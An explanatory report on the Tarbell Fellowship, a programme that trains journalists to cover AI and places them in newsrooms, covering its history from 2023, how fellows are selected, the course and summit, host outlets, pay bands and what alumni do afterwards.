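# The Tarbell Fellowship for AI journalism: selection, training, placements and pay

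## What is the Tarbell Fellowship, and how has it changed since 2023?

The Tarbell Fellowship is a one-year programme that teaches journalists about artificial intelligence, then pays for them to report on it at an established newsroom. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit, runs the programme and has taken on one cohort of fellows a year since 2023. The fellowship is named after Ida Tarbell (1857–1944), the American reporter whose history of the Standard Oil Company, serialised in *McClure's Magazine* from 1902, helped turn public opinion against John D. Rockefeller's monopoly.

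A fellow's year now begins in June with a remote, full-time course called AI Journalism Fundamentals. In August the fellows meet for the Fellowship Summit, a week of talks, workshops and networking. They then spend nine months, from September to May, reporting on AI in a host newsroom, and may be able to stay another year. The Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* page lists the next course for 7 June to 6 August 2027 and the summit, provisionally, for 16 to 20 August. The "three months" of training that the Center advertises are therefore nine weeks of coursework, a week's gap and the summit.

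Unlike later fellows, the first fellows did not have to write about AI, did not all work in newsrooms, and began their year with the summit.

### From global poverty to artificial intelligence

Cillian Crosson launched the fellowship in 2022 within Training for Good, a career organisation he had co-founded the year before with backing from Charity Entrepreneurship, an incubator that helps selected founders start nonprofits. Training for Good ran fellowships that moved people into policy and journalism jobs where it thought they could do a lot of good. Another of its programmes prepared people for careers in EU technology policy. The Tarbell Fellowship therefore began as a way to launch careers, among people close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good.

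Cillian_ and Training for Good (2022) posted the first call for applicants, *Applications for the 2023 Tarbell Fellowship now open (one-year journalism programme)*, on the movement's online forum on 2 September 2022. It invited early-career journalists to cover "important topics such as global poverty and existential risks". Existential risks are threats that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The summary at the top of the post did not mention AI, though many effective altruists already counted it among those risks. Fellows could use their stipend to support a placement at a publication or to freelance. After two weeks together in Oxford, they would work mostly remotely.

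The first cohort's interests were as broad as the invitation. Tarbell described four of the fellows in a funding application on Manifund, a site where donors back charitable projects. Only one was going to cover risks from AI. Of the others, one expected to cover global development, another expected to cover nuclear policy and national security, and the third was writing about intimate partner violence for the *New Yorker*.

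That application, which evidently dates from late 2023, also announced a change for 2024: "we will focus exclusively on supporting fellows covering artificial intelligence". Tarbell had hired staff to suit this focus. Emily Dardaman, its AI journalism lead, had researched the social effects of advanced AI at the consultancy BCG. Shakeel Hashim, its senior AI editor, had been a news editor at *The Economist* and had co-founded a project that connects journalists with AI safety experts.

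Tarbell did not explain in the application why it was dropping the other subjects. The best clue is its recruiting pitch from the same months, in which it told people worried about advanced AI that too few of them considered journalism as a career, and that the dangers (loss of control over AI systems, deliberate misuse, a flood of persuasive misinformation) received far less attention than they deserved. Timing probably mattered too. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, after the first call had closed, and AI was a major news story by the time Tarbell was planning its second cohort.

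The organisation changed more slowly than the programme. When Tarbell advertised its 2024 placements to donors on the giving site Every.org, it still operated under Training for Good's name through a fiscal sponsorship, in which a charity extends its tax-exempt status to a project. The present name was in use by January 2025, when the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism opened an account on the Effective Altruism Forum. The date of the formal break with Training for Good is less clear. By October 2026 the Center had a staff of 12, and Trace's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants, listed Crosson as both president and executive director, along with a treasurer, as one would expect of a separate legal body.

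Outsiders still associate the Center with its origins. Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, called it "close to the AI safety movement", the researchers, advocates and donors who work to prevent harm from advanced AI. Besides running the fellowship, the Center makes grants to individual reporters and funds residencies for senior writers. It also founded *Transformer*, a publication about AI for decision-makers. A $10 million scheme, which Roush (2026) reported in October in *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*, provides grants to whole newsrooms.

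### The five cohorts

The table gives the advertised dates of each round. Some of the numbers of fellows are plans, and the table marks them as such.

| Cohort | Programme dates | Subject | Career stage sought | Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 March 2023 – 29 February 2024 | Neglected global problems, such as poverty and existential risks | Early career (0–5 years) | 5 full-time; 7 by another count |
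| 2024 | March 2024 – March 2025 | AI | Early career | 5 planned |
| 2025 | June 2025 – June 2026 | AI | Early career | 16 |
| 2026 | 8 June 2026 – 31 May 2027 | AI | Early and mid-career; senior fellows from 5 years | 20 planned, 5 of them senior |
| 2027 | 7 June 2027 – May 2028 | AI | Early career; senior fellows from 7 years | Selection due in late March 2027 |

The organisation has given the size of the 2023 cohort both as seven fellows and as five full-time fellows. Both counts come with the same list of destinations, which covers five people: three fellows at *TIME*, one at the news site Coda and one freelancing with the *New Yorker*. The figures agree if the other two fellows were part-time, as the phrase "full-time" suggests, but the organisation does not say so in its fundraising or recruitment material.

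The fellowship year took roughly its current form with the 2024 cohort. Tarbell planned online training from March to May at about ten hours a week, then two weeks in Oxford in June, then nine months in a newsroom from July. The plan no longer included a freelance route. Tarbell also had ideas that year for a six-month scheme called Tarbell Voices, in which 10 to 20 people would write about AI with help from in-house editors, and for an Oxford conference for up to 50 journalists. Neither was among the three programmes Tarbell later described to donors on Every.org, which were the fellowship, residencies and reporting grants.

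The plan for 2024 was to take five fellows, and later totals are consistent with that. In a fundraising appeal last updated in September 2025, the Tarbell Center counted 25 newsroom placements for early-career journalists since the fellowship began, and put its current size at 16 fellows a year. Subtracting those 16 and the four or five fellows from 2023 leaves four or five for 2024. This estimate assumes that the 25 placements include the whole 2025 cohort and that the Center did not count anyone's extension as a second placement, so it cannot confirm the exact number.

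The increase to 16 in 2025 is the largest in the programme's history, and the format changed in the same year. According to the call for applicants, *Tarbell Fellowship 2025*, the preparatory course would last ten weeks and placements would run from September to May, as they have since. The Center also cut the summit from two weeks to one and moved it from Oxford, where much of effective altruism started, to San Francisco. Most of the leading American AI companies have their offices in the Bay Area, so it is a more obvious place to take AI reporters.

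In *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open*, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism (2025) opened the fellowship to mid-career journalists and added a higher-paid tier of senior fellows, for people with at least five years' experience in journalism or AI. Every earlier call had been for people near the start of a career in journalism, although the first also welcomed professionals from other fields who wanted to become journalists. The 2026 fellowship runs from 8 June 2026 to 31 May 2027, according to a Tarbell advertisement on the jobs site Mediabistro, and the fellows are now in their placements.

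The figure of 20 fellows for 2026 comes from the Center's September 2025 appeal for $6.4 million to fund a general expansion. The Center had not yet opened applications, so the 20 places, including the five senior ones, were targets.

For the 2027 cohort, the Center has again raised the minimum for senior fellows, to seven years' professional experience (Roush, 2026, *Tarbell Center fellowship applications are now open*). It now describes the programme as one for "journalists and subject-matter experts". Applications closed on 22 November 2026, and the Center expects to choose its fellows by late March.

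Over five rounds, a programme for beginners has expanded to include experienced reporters. A recent graduate who becomes an AI reporter through the fellowship is probably an addition to the profession. A reporter with seven or more years of experience was quite likely working already, so the Center is paying for a change of beat and a year in which to learn the subject. Both uses of the money produce more coverage of AI, but a count of fellows does not distinguish between them.

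### Why fund AI reporters?

The Center argues that good journalism can make AI development go better, and that newsrooms will not produce enough of it without outside help.

In its September 2025 appeal, the Center listed several ways reporters can help. Where no law requires AI companies to follow their published policies on dangerous capabilities, reporters can at least check whether they do. They can also trace corporate lobbying. The Center's examples were Leading the Future, a pro-AI political fund, and the industry's influence over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. A reporter who knows the field might recognise an AI incident as early evidence of a larger danger when a generalist would miss it. Reporters can also give officials, company employees and other decision-makers the accurate accounts they need. In its 2025 call for fellows, the Center likewise said that journalists can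 lead the public debate, build interest in particular policies and hold the major AI companies to account.

Most news outlets lack dependable revenue, so they put off expensive work such as investigating an AI company or a lobbying campaign. Editors with few staff follow the day's news, and even a technology desk that takes AI seriously tends to cover new models and funding rounds before a technical research finding or a change of policy in China. In its earlier appeal on Every.org, Tarbell estimated that there were "just a few dozen full-time AI reporters". It did not explain how it arrived at this number, which must have grown since. If the estimate was roughly right, a cohort of 16 was a sizeable addition to the field, which partly explains why donors might find such a small programme attractive.

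The Center's argument about expertise is more contentious. It lists among the obstacles to good coverage "scepticism among journalists" about whether transformative AI, meaning AI that would remake society, could arrive within 20 years or endanger society at large. It attributes this scepticism to how few journalists have studied the research on AI's capabilities and risks. Someone who thinks those risks are overblown could accept the Center's points about newsroom budgets and still reject this one. If most sceptical reporters have not looked at the evidence, a course that takes them through it is ordinary professional training, but if a well-informed reporter can reasonably remain a sceptic, treating scepticism as an obstacle looks closer to advocacy. In a statement of purpose on the nonprofit jobs site Idealist, the Center wrote that it chooses whom to fund for "merit and understanding,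 not ideological alignment".

The Center also makes its case differently to different audiences. In 2025 it told readers of the Effective Altruism Forum that people who want to reduce risks from advanced AI neglect journalism as a career. In the 2027 announcement on Talking Biz News, a trade site for business journalists, it said the aim was to provide newsrooms with "the capacity they need" to cover a consequential technology. The two pitches are compatible, but the second does not mention that worry about AI risk was part of the programme's motivation.

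There is some outside evidence for the claim that ordinary coverage suffers from a lack of knowledge. Several Tarbell journalists have contacted Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, for articles. In a comment reproduced by Trace, he wrote that they were often less experienced than their senior colleagues but had read the paper in question, asked critical questions and made far fewer factual errors than he was used to. He was recommending a $10,000 donation at the time, so this is a supporter's view, but it draws on his own experience of being interviewed.

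Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long-running newsletter on AI, was less sure in a November 2025 review, also on Trace. He doubted that the area needed more investment or that people trying to do this work needed fellowships, since there was "a lot more tech reporting and more every day". He still thought that journalism in general needed to improve, and was content for the Center to have more money. His objection applies mainly to the idea that there are too few stories about AI, and is weaker against the Center's complaint about stories that are slow and costly to produce.

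The Center has nevertheless set long-term goals for the number of stories it supports. On Every.org, it said it hoped to support 1,000 high-quality pieces on AI at major outlets by 2029. By September 2025, its target was 10,000 pieces by 2030.

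## How are fellows chosen, and what are they taught?

The Tarbell Center takes about six months to choose a cohort. For 2027, it accepted applications from 28 September to 22 November 2026. It scheduled a work test for December and January, an interview with its staff for January or February, interviews with newsrooms for February and March, and a decision for late March. The 2026 round, which the Center described in more detail, had the same stages.

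### From application to offer

According to Opportunities for Africans, a listings site that reposted the call, the 2026 application took less than an hour and asked for a CV, answers to some short questions and one to three writing samples. The form has hardly changed since the second cohort. *Tarbell Fellowship 2024* (Cillian_, 2023) asked for a CV, short essays on why the candidate would suit the fellowship, and one to three samples of 500 to 2,000 words. Samples show how well someone writes with plenty of time and perhaps a good editor, but they are weaker evidence of how that person would handle an unfamiliar story due the same day.

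In 2026 the work test took two to three hours, and Tarbell described it as a timed writing task on AI journalism. The Center wants people who can quickly get to the heart of a new topic and write good copy to a tight deadline, and this is the only stage that tests both directly. It probably also helps the Center compare working reporters with candidates who may have no published articles, such as machine learning researchers.

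Candidates then had a one-hour interview with a member of the Center's team. The Center has said little about what it asks. An interview is a reasonable way to assess the traits on its list that a writing test would miss, such as persistence after repeated rejection and openness to criticism.

Finally, candidates had one to three interviews with newsrooms that might host them. A finalist in 2026 could therefore spend up to nine hours on the process, including the form.

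For the 2024 cohort, Tarbell planned to select fellows in early January, then introduce them to newsrooms, arrange interviews and settle placements by March. For 2027, newsrooms meet the candidates before the Center selects anyone. The newer order lowers the risk of choosing a fellow whom no editor wants, and it gives editors some influence over who becomes a fellow. It may also count against a strong candidate whose interests do not fit any newsroom's vacancy that year. The Center has not explained how it weighs editors' opinions against its own, or whether a candidate can win a place without an offer from a host.

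### How hard is it to get in?

Seven people won places in the first cohort from more than 950 applications, an acceptance rate of about 0.7%. The rate is about 0.5% if only the five full-time fellows are counted.

Comparable totals for 2024 and 2025 are hard to find. For 2026, the Tarbell Center's *Program Director, Fellowship*, a job advertisement with a deadline of 8 March 2026, gives 20 fellows from more than 1,600 applicants, or about one in 80. The Center was still due to hold interviews that month, so 20 was the number of places it planned to fill. On these figures, applications rose by about two-thirds between the first cohort and the fourth while places nearly tripled, so an applicant's chances improved.

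The Center calls the fellowship "one of the most competitive journalism programs in the world", and it accepts a small share of applicants even for this kind of scheme. The Allbritton Journalism Institute (2026), which runs a two-year training programme in Washington, chose 12 fellows from more than 600 applicants, or about 2%.

Acceptance rates depend heavily on who applies. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism recruits widely, and its application form is quick to complete. For the 2026 round, it held online information sessions timed for India, China, South Africa, Europe, Australia and both American coasts. Many of the people it reached would have needed a visa to take up a placement, and the Center has become less encouraging about visas. In its 2025 call, as reposted by Funds for Individuals, it said it would "endeavour to support fellows in acquiring visas", but a year later it offered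 to help "in some cases".

The Tarbell Center says the 2027 fellowship is mainly for people who already have the right to work in the United States, the United Kingdom or Hong Kong, where its partner newsrooms are. As of September 2026, those newsrooms were in Hong Kong, London, Los Angeles, New York, San Francisco, Seattle and Washington. Visa sponsorship is "uncommon" and needs the host's approval. Applicants without the right to work therefore have a much smaller chance than the overall acceptance rate suggests, and those with it have a better chance. Fellows cannot combine the year with a graduate degree or another training programme.

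The Center expects its new programme director to increase applications to at least 2,000 a year and expand the fellowship to 30 or more fellows. With exactly 2,000 applicants and 30 fellows, the acceptance rate would be 1.5%.

### Who the Center is looking for

The 2023 call for applications from Cillian_ and Training for Good was for beginners and career changers. The list of requirements, which Opportunities for Africans reposted, began with "ambitious for impact", meaning a commitment to improving the world, followed by passion for journalism. Tarbell said it would put potential ahead of experience and accept comparable work in law or research in place of newsroom work.

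When the programme narrowed to AI for 2024, expertise in AI became the top selection criterion. Cillian_ wanted people with "a deep understanding of artificial intelligence" who might become exceptional journalists. He expected many fellows to have worked in technology journalism, machine learning research or AI governance, which deals with the laws, policies and institutions for controlling AI. The programme was inviting AI specialists to try journalism at least as much as it was inviting journalists to learn about AI.

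The next two calls for applications on the Effective Altruism Forum show a more important change in whom the fellowship wanted. *Tarbell Fellowship 2025* described ideal applicants as people who wanted a career in journalism and were "concerned about the potential risks" of advanced AI. For 2026, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism wanted people who were "thinking deeply about the implications" of transformative AI. Someone who had studied the risks and decided they were small would fit only the 2026 description.

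It is unclear how much the earlier wording affected the choice of fellows. The version of the 2025 call on Funds for Individuals, a general site for grant seekers, listed only a deep interest in AI and its effects on society. Concern about risk may have been a real criterion, or Tarbell may have included it only for forum readers, who were likely to share it. The longer lists of criteria for 2024, 2025 and 2026 all included open-mindedness, which Tarbell defined as wanting to understand the truth of a story even when it conflicts with one's prior beliefs.

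By 2026 the programme also seemed aimed more at journalists. In an advertisement on Journo Resources, a British site for journalism jobs, the Tarbell Center put passion for journalism first and AI expertise second. The Center dropped its promise to favour potential over experience and its suggestion that law or research could replace newsroom work. But newsroom experience was still only "desirable", and work on a student newspaper counted. The 2027 call mentions subject-matter experts, which still leaves room for specialists without a career in journalism.

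In 2026, senior fellows needed five years' experience in either journalism or AI, so an AI policy researcher could qualify without having worked in a newsroom. The minimum rises to seven years for 2027, and Roush reported that the senior places go to the fellows with "the strongest track records of prior achievement".

### What fellows learn

The 2023 call offered speakers, mentors and a summit, but no course on AI. Tarbell added one when it made AI the programme's only subject. The table shows how the training has grown since then. The totals are estimates that assume "full-time" means 40 hours a week.

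| Cohort | Course before placement | Hours a week | Total hours | Summit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | None advertised | – | – | Two weeks in Oxford |
| 2024 | 8 weeks | About 10 | About 80 | Two weeks in Oxford, with events in London |
| 2025 | 10 weeks | 10–40 | 100–400 | One week in San Francisco |
| 2026 | 10 weeks | Full-time | About 400 | One week in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 2027 | 9 weeks | Full-time | About 360 | One week, provisionally in August |

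In 2024, fellows could fit the course around a job. Since 2026, they have had to keep most of the summer free for it. The 2025 workload of 10 to 40 hours looks transitional, though the Center did not explain whether it varied by week or by fellow. The 2027 course is a week shorter than the 2026 course.

The Tarbell Center does not appear to have published a syllabus, and only the broad headings of its course are public. In 2024 they were the technical basics of AI and the basics of AI governance, and in 2025 the Tarbell Center added the basics of journalism. By comparison, the Pulitzer Center, a nonprofit that supports journalism, publicly posts videos and slides from its own AI course for reporters, the AI Spotlight Series. These include an introduction to deep learning and a lesson on holding AI companies and users to account.

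The job advertisement for a programme director gives some idea of what may come under those headings, since the director will shape the curriculum. The Tarbell Center was open to either an experienced journalist or an AI specialist. It expected the specialist to understand three technical subjects:

- transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models;
- scaling laws, which describe how models improve with more data and computing power;
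- evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do and how it behaves.

On governance, the specialist should know about responsible scaling policies, in which AI companies commit to stronger precautions as their models become more capable, and compute governance, the idea of controlling AI through the chips and data centres it needs. A course on AI for reporters would probably cover most of this, but these are qualifications for a member of staff and do not show what fellows study or for how long.

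Even less information is available about what fellows are taught about risk. The Tarbell Center's 2026 advertisement on Journo Resources mentioned terrorists using AI to start pandemics, devastating cyberattacks and authoritarian regimes strengthening their control, but not loss of control over AI systems, which was in the pitch for the 2024 cohort. These passages were meant to attract applicants, so they are a poor guide to the reading list. The Center says it has also supported stories on climate impacts and mass discrimination, which suggests that its interests are wider than catastrophe.

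There is no public reading list, so outsiders also cannot tell whether the course teaches the best arguments for scepticism about transformative AI alongside the best arguments for worrying about it, or treats scepticism as a mistake to correct.

In its first notice for 2024, Tarbell promised guest lectures, readings and assignments for fellows to do in pairs. Ogar (2023) reposted the notice in *Tarbell Fellowship Program 2024 for Early-career Journalists (up to $50,000)*. Tarbell also told donors there would be writing assignments. The 2025 course kept the paired work. Since 2026 the Center has advertised a "custom curriculum" and graded assignments, without specifying who grades them or whether a fellow can fail.

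The Center gives little detail about which reporting skills it teaches. The closest thing to a list comes from Tarbell Voices, a separate scheme for writers planned for 2024, whose workshops were to cover writing pitches, research, preliminary interviews and journalistic style. The Center has not explained how one course serves both people from machine learning laboratories, who would need all of these skills, and reporters with ten years' experience, who would need few of them.

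Past speakers include Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic; Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board; Kevin Roose, a technology journalist; and senior reporters from the *Financial Times*, Bloomberg and *TIME*. The Center lists them together, so it is unclear who spoke on the course and who at the summit. A fellow might later need to write about Clark or Toner, or call them for comment. Such contacts are useful to a new AI reporter, who will also have to be willing to write unflattering stories about them.

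There is little evidence yet on how well the training works. In September 2025, Marius Hobbhahn commented on Trace that Tarbell journalists come to interviews well prepared. This is encouraging, but the 2025 cohort only began its placements that month, so most of the reporters he had dealt with must have had an earlier, lighter version of the training or none. The Center also picks its fellows from a very large pool, partly for their knowledge of AI, and many of them would probably have read the paper before the interview without the training. Separating the effect of the course from that of selection would require comparing fellows with similar candidates who narrowly missed a place, and the Center does not seem to have published such a comparison.

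### The summit and the mentors

The first fellows met for a summit in Oxford from 1 to 14 March 2023, at the start of their year. No course came before it, so the summit had to provide most of the group's shared training. In 2024 Tarbell scheduled it for 17 to 28 June, after the online course. In 2025 Tarbell moved the summit to California and shortened it to one week. It is now the last stage of training before the placement.

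The Center pays for travel and accommodation. Fellows now arrive after nine or ten weeks of lessons, so they have less need for another two weeks of lectures. They cannot easily get to know one another or meet possible sources during a remote course, and a week is probably enough to start doing both. In 2024 and 2025 Tarbell promised networking with experts from leading AI organisations. For 2026 it promised events with leading AI reporters instead, and in its 2027 announcement it again offers access to researchers and experts.

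Since its first call for applications, the Center has offered fellows feedback and mentorship from "experienced journalists", in much the same words each time. It has not said in its calls who these journalists are, how it pairs them with fellows or how often they meet.

Under the 2026 call, senior fellows had to spend about five hours a week on mentoring and workshops during the ten-week course, on top of their own training. That is about 50 hours each, or 250 hours in total if the Center filled its five planned senior places. This is substantial help for a programme whose new director was to inherit a team of two. It also suits a mixed cohort, because a senior fellow from AI research can explain a technical paper to reporters, and a senior reporter can show researchers how to handle a reluctant source. It is less certain that senior fellows in the 2027 cohort will have the same duty.

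During their placements, fellows work as full members of a newsroom, so their editors presumably provide most of the day-to-day guidance. The Center expects its programme director to set milestones and track progress, but it has not said whether the summer mentors stay in touch.

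## Where do fellows work, what are they paid, and what do they do afterwards?

During a placement, the host's editors direct a fellow's work, and the Tarbell Center pays for it.

### How a placement works

Tarbell planned to place each 2024 fellow individually, matching their skills to a newsroom's needs, probably on a technology or politics desk. Newsrooms now interview candidates before the Center chooses its fellows. In its 2026 call, reposted by Opportunities for Africans, the Center said that "placement details vary by outlet".

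Fellows probably don't all have the same kind of employer. Roush (2025) reported in *Hart now covering AI for The Verge* that the technology site had hired Robert Hart as a reporter in London, with a Senior Fellowship from the Center supporting his work. That sounds like a job at *The Verge* with outside funding. The Tarbell Center may itself employ at least some foreign fellows, because it says in its 2027 terms that it would like to sponsor visas itself when it can, and a visa sponsor is usually the employer. The difference matters to fellows because the employer normally handles tax, sick pay and leave.

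For *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, Tani (2025) spoke to people familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC News and Vox Media, which owns *The Verge*. They said fellows work under the outlets' own editors, not Tarbell. *The Verge* treats its fellows largely like junior employees.

In 2025 the news site Semafor, where Tani is the media editor, took on a fellow and ended the agreement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work. Tani did not name the fellow or say why the agreement ended, whether the fellow found another host, or whether the fellow kept the stipend. The Center had advertised the 2025 placements as "fully-funded", so ending one early probably costs a newsroom little money.

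Successful placements can last longer than nine months. In its 2025 call, the Tarbell Fellowship said it was open to funding "extensions up to 24 months" if there was mutual interest, which could mean two extra years or two years in total. The 2027 terms say one more year is possible, for a total of 21 months in the newsroom, but do not specify who would pay for it. The Center did pay for some earlier fellows to stay on for 12 months.

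A second year is useful to a reporter who spent the first one finding sources. It also postpones the newsroom's decision about whether the reporter is worth paying for.

### Which newsrooms take fellows

The first cohort's placements were at *TIME* and Coda. By December 2025, according to Tani, *TIME* had had four fellows on staff, which means it had taken only one more since the original three. The fourth was presumably Harry Booth, whom the Tarbell Center named in its September 2025 appeal. The appeal also named five fellows at other outlets:

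- Rocket Drew at *The Information*, a technology business publication;
- Aisha Down at *The Guardian*;
- Vincent Chow at the *South China Morning Post* in Hong Kong;
- Jakub Kraus at *Lawfare*, which covers law and national security;
- Nilesh Christopher at the *Los Angeles Times*.

The Tarbell Fellowship's 2025 call listed 12 host organisations, ranging from large outlets such as the *Los Angeles Times* and *MIT Technology Review* to small specialist publications such as Platformer, ChinaTalk and Understanding AI. Bloomberg, *The Guardian* and NBC News were not on that list but also took fellows from the 2025 cohort. A fellow at Bloomberg can reach far more readers than one at a small newsletter, but is one of a very large number of reporters. With only a handful of colleagues, a fellow at a newsletter could write a large share of what it publishes, and its readers may include many of the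 people who make AI policy.

More recently, the Center seems to have concentrated on outlets with large general audiences. In September 2025 it planned to partner with at least five of the most prestigious outlets, and gave the *Washington Post*, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Financial Times* as examples. The partner newsrooms it listed in October 2026 include NPR, CBS News, CNBC, *USA Today*, *Fortune*, TechCrunch, *Science* and *Scientific American*, as well as two local newsrooms in cities with large technology industries, the *Seattle Times* and the *San Francisco Standard*. The Center does not separate the 2026 cohort's hosts from past or future partners, so some may not have a fellow at present.

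The current partners are in five American cities, London and Hong Kong. None is in the European Union, although Euractiv, which covers EU politics from Brussels, was a host for 2025. This is a noticeable gap for a programme about AI, since the EU has one of the most extensive AI laws in the world. The Center says the list of partners may change.

### What fellows are paid

Advertised pay has risen sharply since applications for the 2025 cohort opened.

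| Cohort | Fellows | Senior fellows | What sets the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Up to $50,000 | – | – |
| 2024 | $35,000–50,000 | – | Location and personal circumstances |
| 2025 | Up to $50,000 in the call; up to $70,000 by September 2025 | No advertised band | – |
| 2026 | $60,000–80,000 | $90,000–110,000 | Location |
| 2027 | $75,000–120,000 | $115,000–135,000 | Cost of living in the host city and, below senior level, years of experience |

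In 2024, the Tarbell Fellowship considered a fellow's personal circumstances when setting pay, which could have helped someone with children or debts. By 2026, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism mentioned only location, apart from the higher pay band for senior fellows. For 2027, it has added years of professional experience as a factor for ordinary fellows, so the two bands now overlap. An experienced ordinary fellow in an expensive city could earn $120,000, which is $5,000 more than a senior fellow in the cheapest city.

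The Center first advertised the senior band for 2026, but it was funding experienced reporters before then. Hart, who had led breaking news coverage of science, technology and health as a senior reporter at *Forbes* in London, already had a Senior Fellowship in September 2025. The Center has not explained the pay increases, but someone in his position would have been hard to recruit for $50,000, particularly in London or New York.

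It is unclear whether these sums are annual rates or totals for the nine-month placement, but the Center's calls for applications suggest they are totals. In 2024 the Tarbell Fellowship offered up to $50,000 "for the duration of their placement", and the Tarbell Center used the same phrase on Journo Resources to describe its 2026 stipends.

Other descriptions suggest that the stipend is an annual rate. In its application to Manifund donors, Tarbell described the 2024 stipend as "up to $50,000 pro rata", which in British job advertisements normally means a yearly rate reduced in proportion to the time worked. The salary line on Journo Resources gives the 2026 range as "pa", or per year, although the text below it ties the money to the placement. *Tarbell Fellow* (2025), a listing on the National Association of Black Journalists' jobs board, also gives the range "per year". These two listings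 are weak evidence, because job boards often have a salary field that assumes a yearly figure.

The 2024 and 2026 figures are probably totals for the placement, but the 2027 figures could be either totals or annual pay. The Tarbell Center calls the 2027 money a salary on its site, and salaries are usually quoted by the year, though the same sums appear as a "stipend" in the announcement that Roush published.

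A fellow in the 2026 cohort who is paid $60,000, the bottom of the band, earns $6,667 a month for nine months if that figure is the total for the placement. If it is an annual rate, the fellow earns $5,000 a month and has received $45,000 by the end of May.

The calls for the 2024, 2025 and 2026 cohorts all linked the stipend to the placement, and none offered separate pay for the course, so fellows appear to be unpaid while they study. If so, a fellow who receives $60,000 for the placement has $5,000 a month over the 12-month programme. If the $60,000 is instead an annual rate, the fellow would have $45,000 for the year, or $3,750 a month.

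The course is now full-time, so if training is unpaid, a reporter who leaves a staff job in June would have no income until September. People without savings might have to turn down a place. Unpaid training would have been a minor problem in 2024, when fellows could keep another job.

Even on the least generous reading of its pay, the Tarbell Fellowship pays well for an AI journalism program. The Pulitzer Center's AI Accountability Fellowship provides up to $25,000 over ten months, according to the center's *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows*, but it supports investigations by freelancers and staff reporters rather than placing them in new newsrooms.

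### What fellows do next

Two members of the first cohort soon found staff jobs. In its late-2023 application, which gives only first names, Tarbell reported that *TIME* had hired Anna and Semafor had hired Mathias. A third fellow, Will, had received philanthropic funding to report on AI risk, and another, Yasmin, had an article coming out in the *New Yorker*.

Tarbell also mentioned that an article Yasmin wrote about nursing homes in 2022, before the fellowship began in March 2023, was "likely to result in major legislative change". The article is evidence that Tarbell picked a talented reporter, but not of what the programme did for her.

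The main statistic on later careers comes from the September 2025 appeal, in which the Tarbell Center said that 42% of its full-time alumni had "successfully transitioned to journalism roles at leading outlets so far". The rest were freelancing, had taken extensions funded by the Center or had moved to what it called impactful roles outside journalism. The Center counted extensions separately, so the 42% should be in jobs it does not fund. It did not define a leading outlet or say whether the jobs had to involve AI.

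The 42% figure must be based on very few people. Of the Center's 25 placements by then, 16 were in the 2025 cohort, which had only just started and so had no alumni yet. The 2023 and 2024 cohorts had about a dozen people at most. For any group smaller than 19, the only fraction that rounds to 42% is five out of 12. Seven fellows from 2023 and five from 2024 would make 12, so probably five people had found such jobs. A difference of one person would have changed the figure to 50% or 33%.

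This explanation does not fit perfectly, because the Tarbell Center has said that only five of the 2023 fellows were full-time. That would make ten full-time alumni in total, and no share of ten people comes to 42%. On Every.org, the Center gives the same percentage for "fellowship alumni", without specifying full-time, which fits a group of 12 better. The 2025 cohort has since finished its nine months, so an updated figure could cover more than twice as many people.

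As with the training, there is no comparison with candidates who narrowly missed a place, so even data on more alumni would not show how much the fellowship helped their careers. The programme would have made no difference on this measure if 42% of those candidates also found jobs at leading outlets, but a large difference if only 10% did.

Senior fellows make the statistic even harder to interpret. Hart was working at a well-known outlet before the fellowship, so a staff job afterwards would return him to a similar position, though perhaps with a new specialism. For experienced reporters, a better measure would be whether they continue to cover AI, and how well.

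Tarbell set itself roughly this kind of test in the late-2023 application, where it put a 60% probability on at least one in five of the 2024 fellows working in a major newsroom five years later and devoting at least 20% of their writing to AI. It defined a major newsroom as one with more than five million readers a month. The test is more precise than the 42% figure because it specifies the size of the outlet, the subject and the date, but it is a low bar, since one fellow from a cohort of five would meet it. The result is not due until about 2029.

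### Is the fellowship worth the money?

The most detailed praise for the fellows' accuracy comes from Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who was recommending a donation to the Tarbell Center. In a comment on its appeal, he wrote that fellows often wrote better articles than their senior colleagues, and specified that he did not mean articles that agreed with him. He also thought they cared more about accuracy than about an attention-grabbing headline. He is well placed to spot mistakes in stories about his own work, but he cannot judge the fellows' reporting on subjects such as lobbying or data centres from his interviews with them.

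Marcus Abramovitch, who gave $7,500, was also positive overall. But he worried that Tarbell wanted to grow very quickly and had not been "that cost effective", though he admitted he had not done many calculations. He saw Hobbhahn's recommendation as a great sign, so the two donors' approval is not fully independent.

A rough calculation shows that his worry depends partly on how many alumni would have found jobs at leading outlets without the fellowship. At $50,000 a fellow, the highest stipend in the early calls, and with 42% of alumni finding such jobs, the programme would spend about $119,000 in stipends for each one. If half of those alumni would have found similar jobs anyway, each additional job would cost about $238,000. Neither figure includes staff, teaching or the summit. But the money also pays for nine months of reporting, which may be worth having whatever the fellow does next.

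The cost of each fellow has since gone up. If the Center filled its 20 planned places for 2026, five of them senior, and each advertised stipend covers the whole placement, stipends would total between $1.35 million and $1.75 million. For 2027, a senior fellow on the highest stipend will cost almost twice as much as an ordinary fellow on the lowest. The Center would need to show that experienced reporters produce much better work, or reach much larger audiences, to justify the difference.

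Zvi Mowshowitz doubted in November 2025 that people trying to do this work needed fellowships, but he thought the cost counted in the programme's favour. In his review, reproduced on Trace's entry for the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, he called it "a small amount of money per person" that could help people get on their feet. That is a good argument for a beginner's $50,000 stipend, but a less convincing one for a $135,000 salary for someone with at least seven years' experience. Mowshowitz also knew of at least one person who had done good work with the Center's support, and he described his confidence in the review as medium.

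Tani, who was not a donor and was uneasy about the funding, still thought that fellows had produced "legitimately newsworthy scoops". Some of their work was positive about AI, and some was critical of OpenAI or Anthropic.

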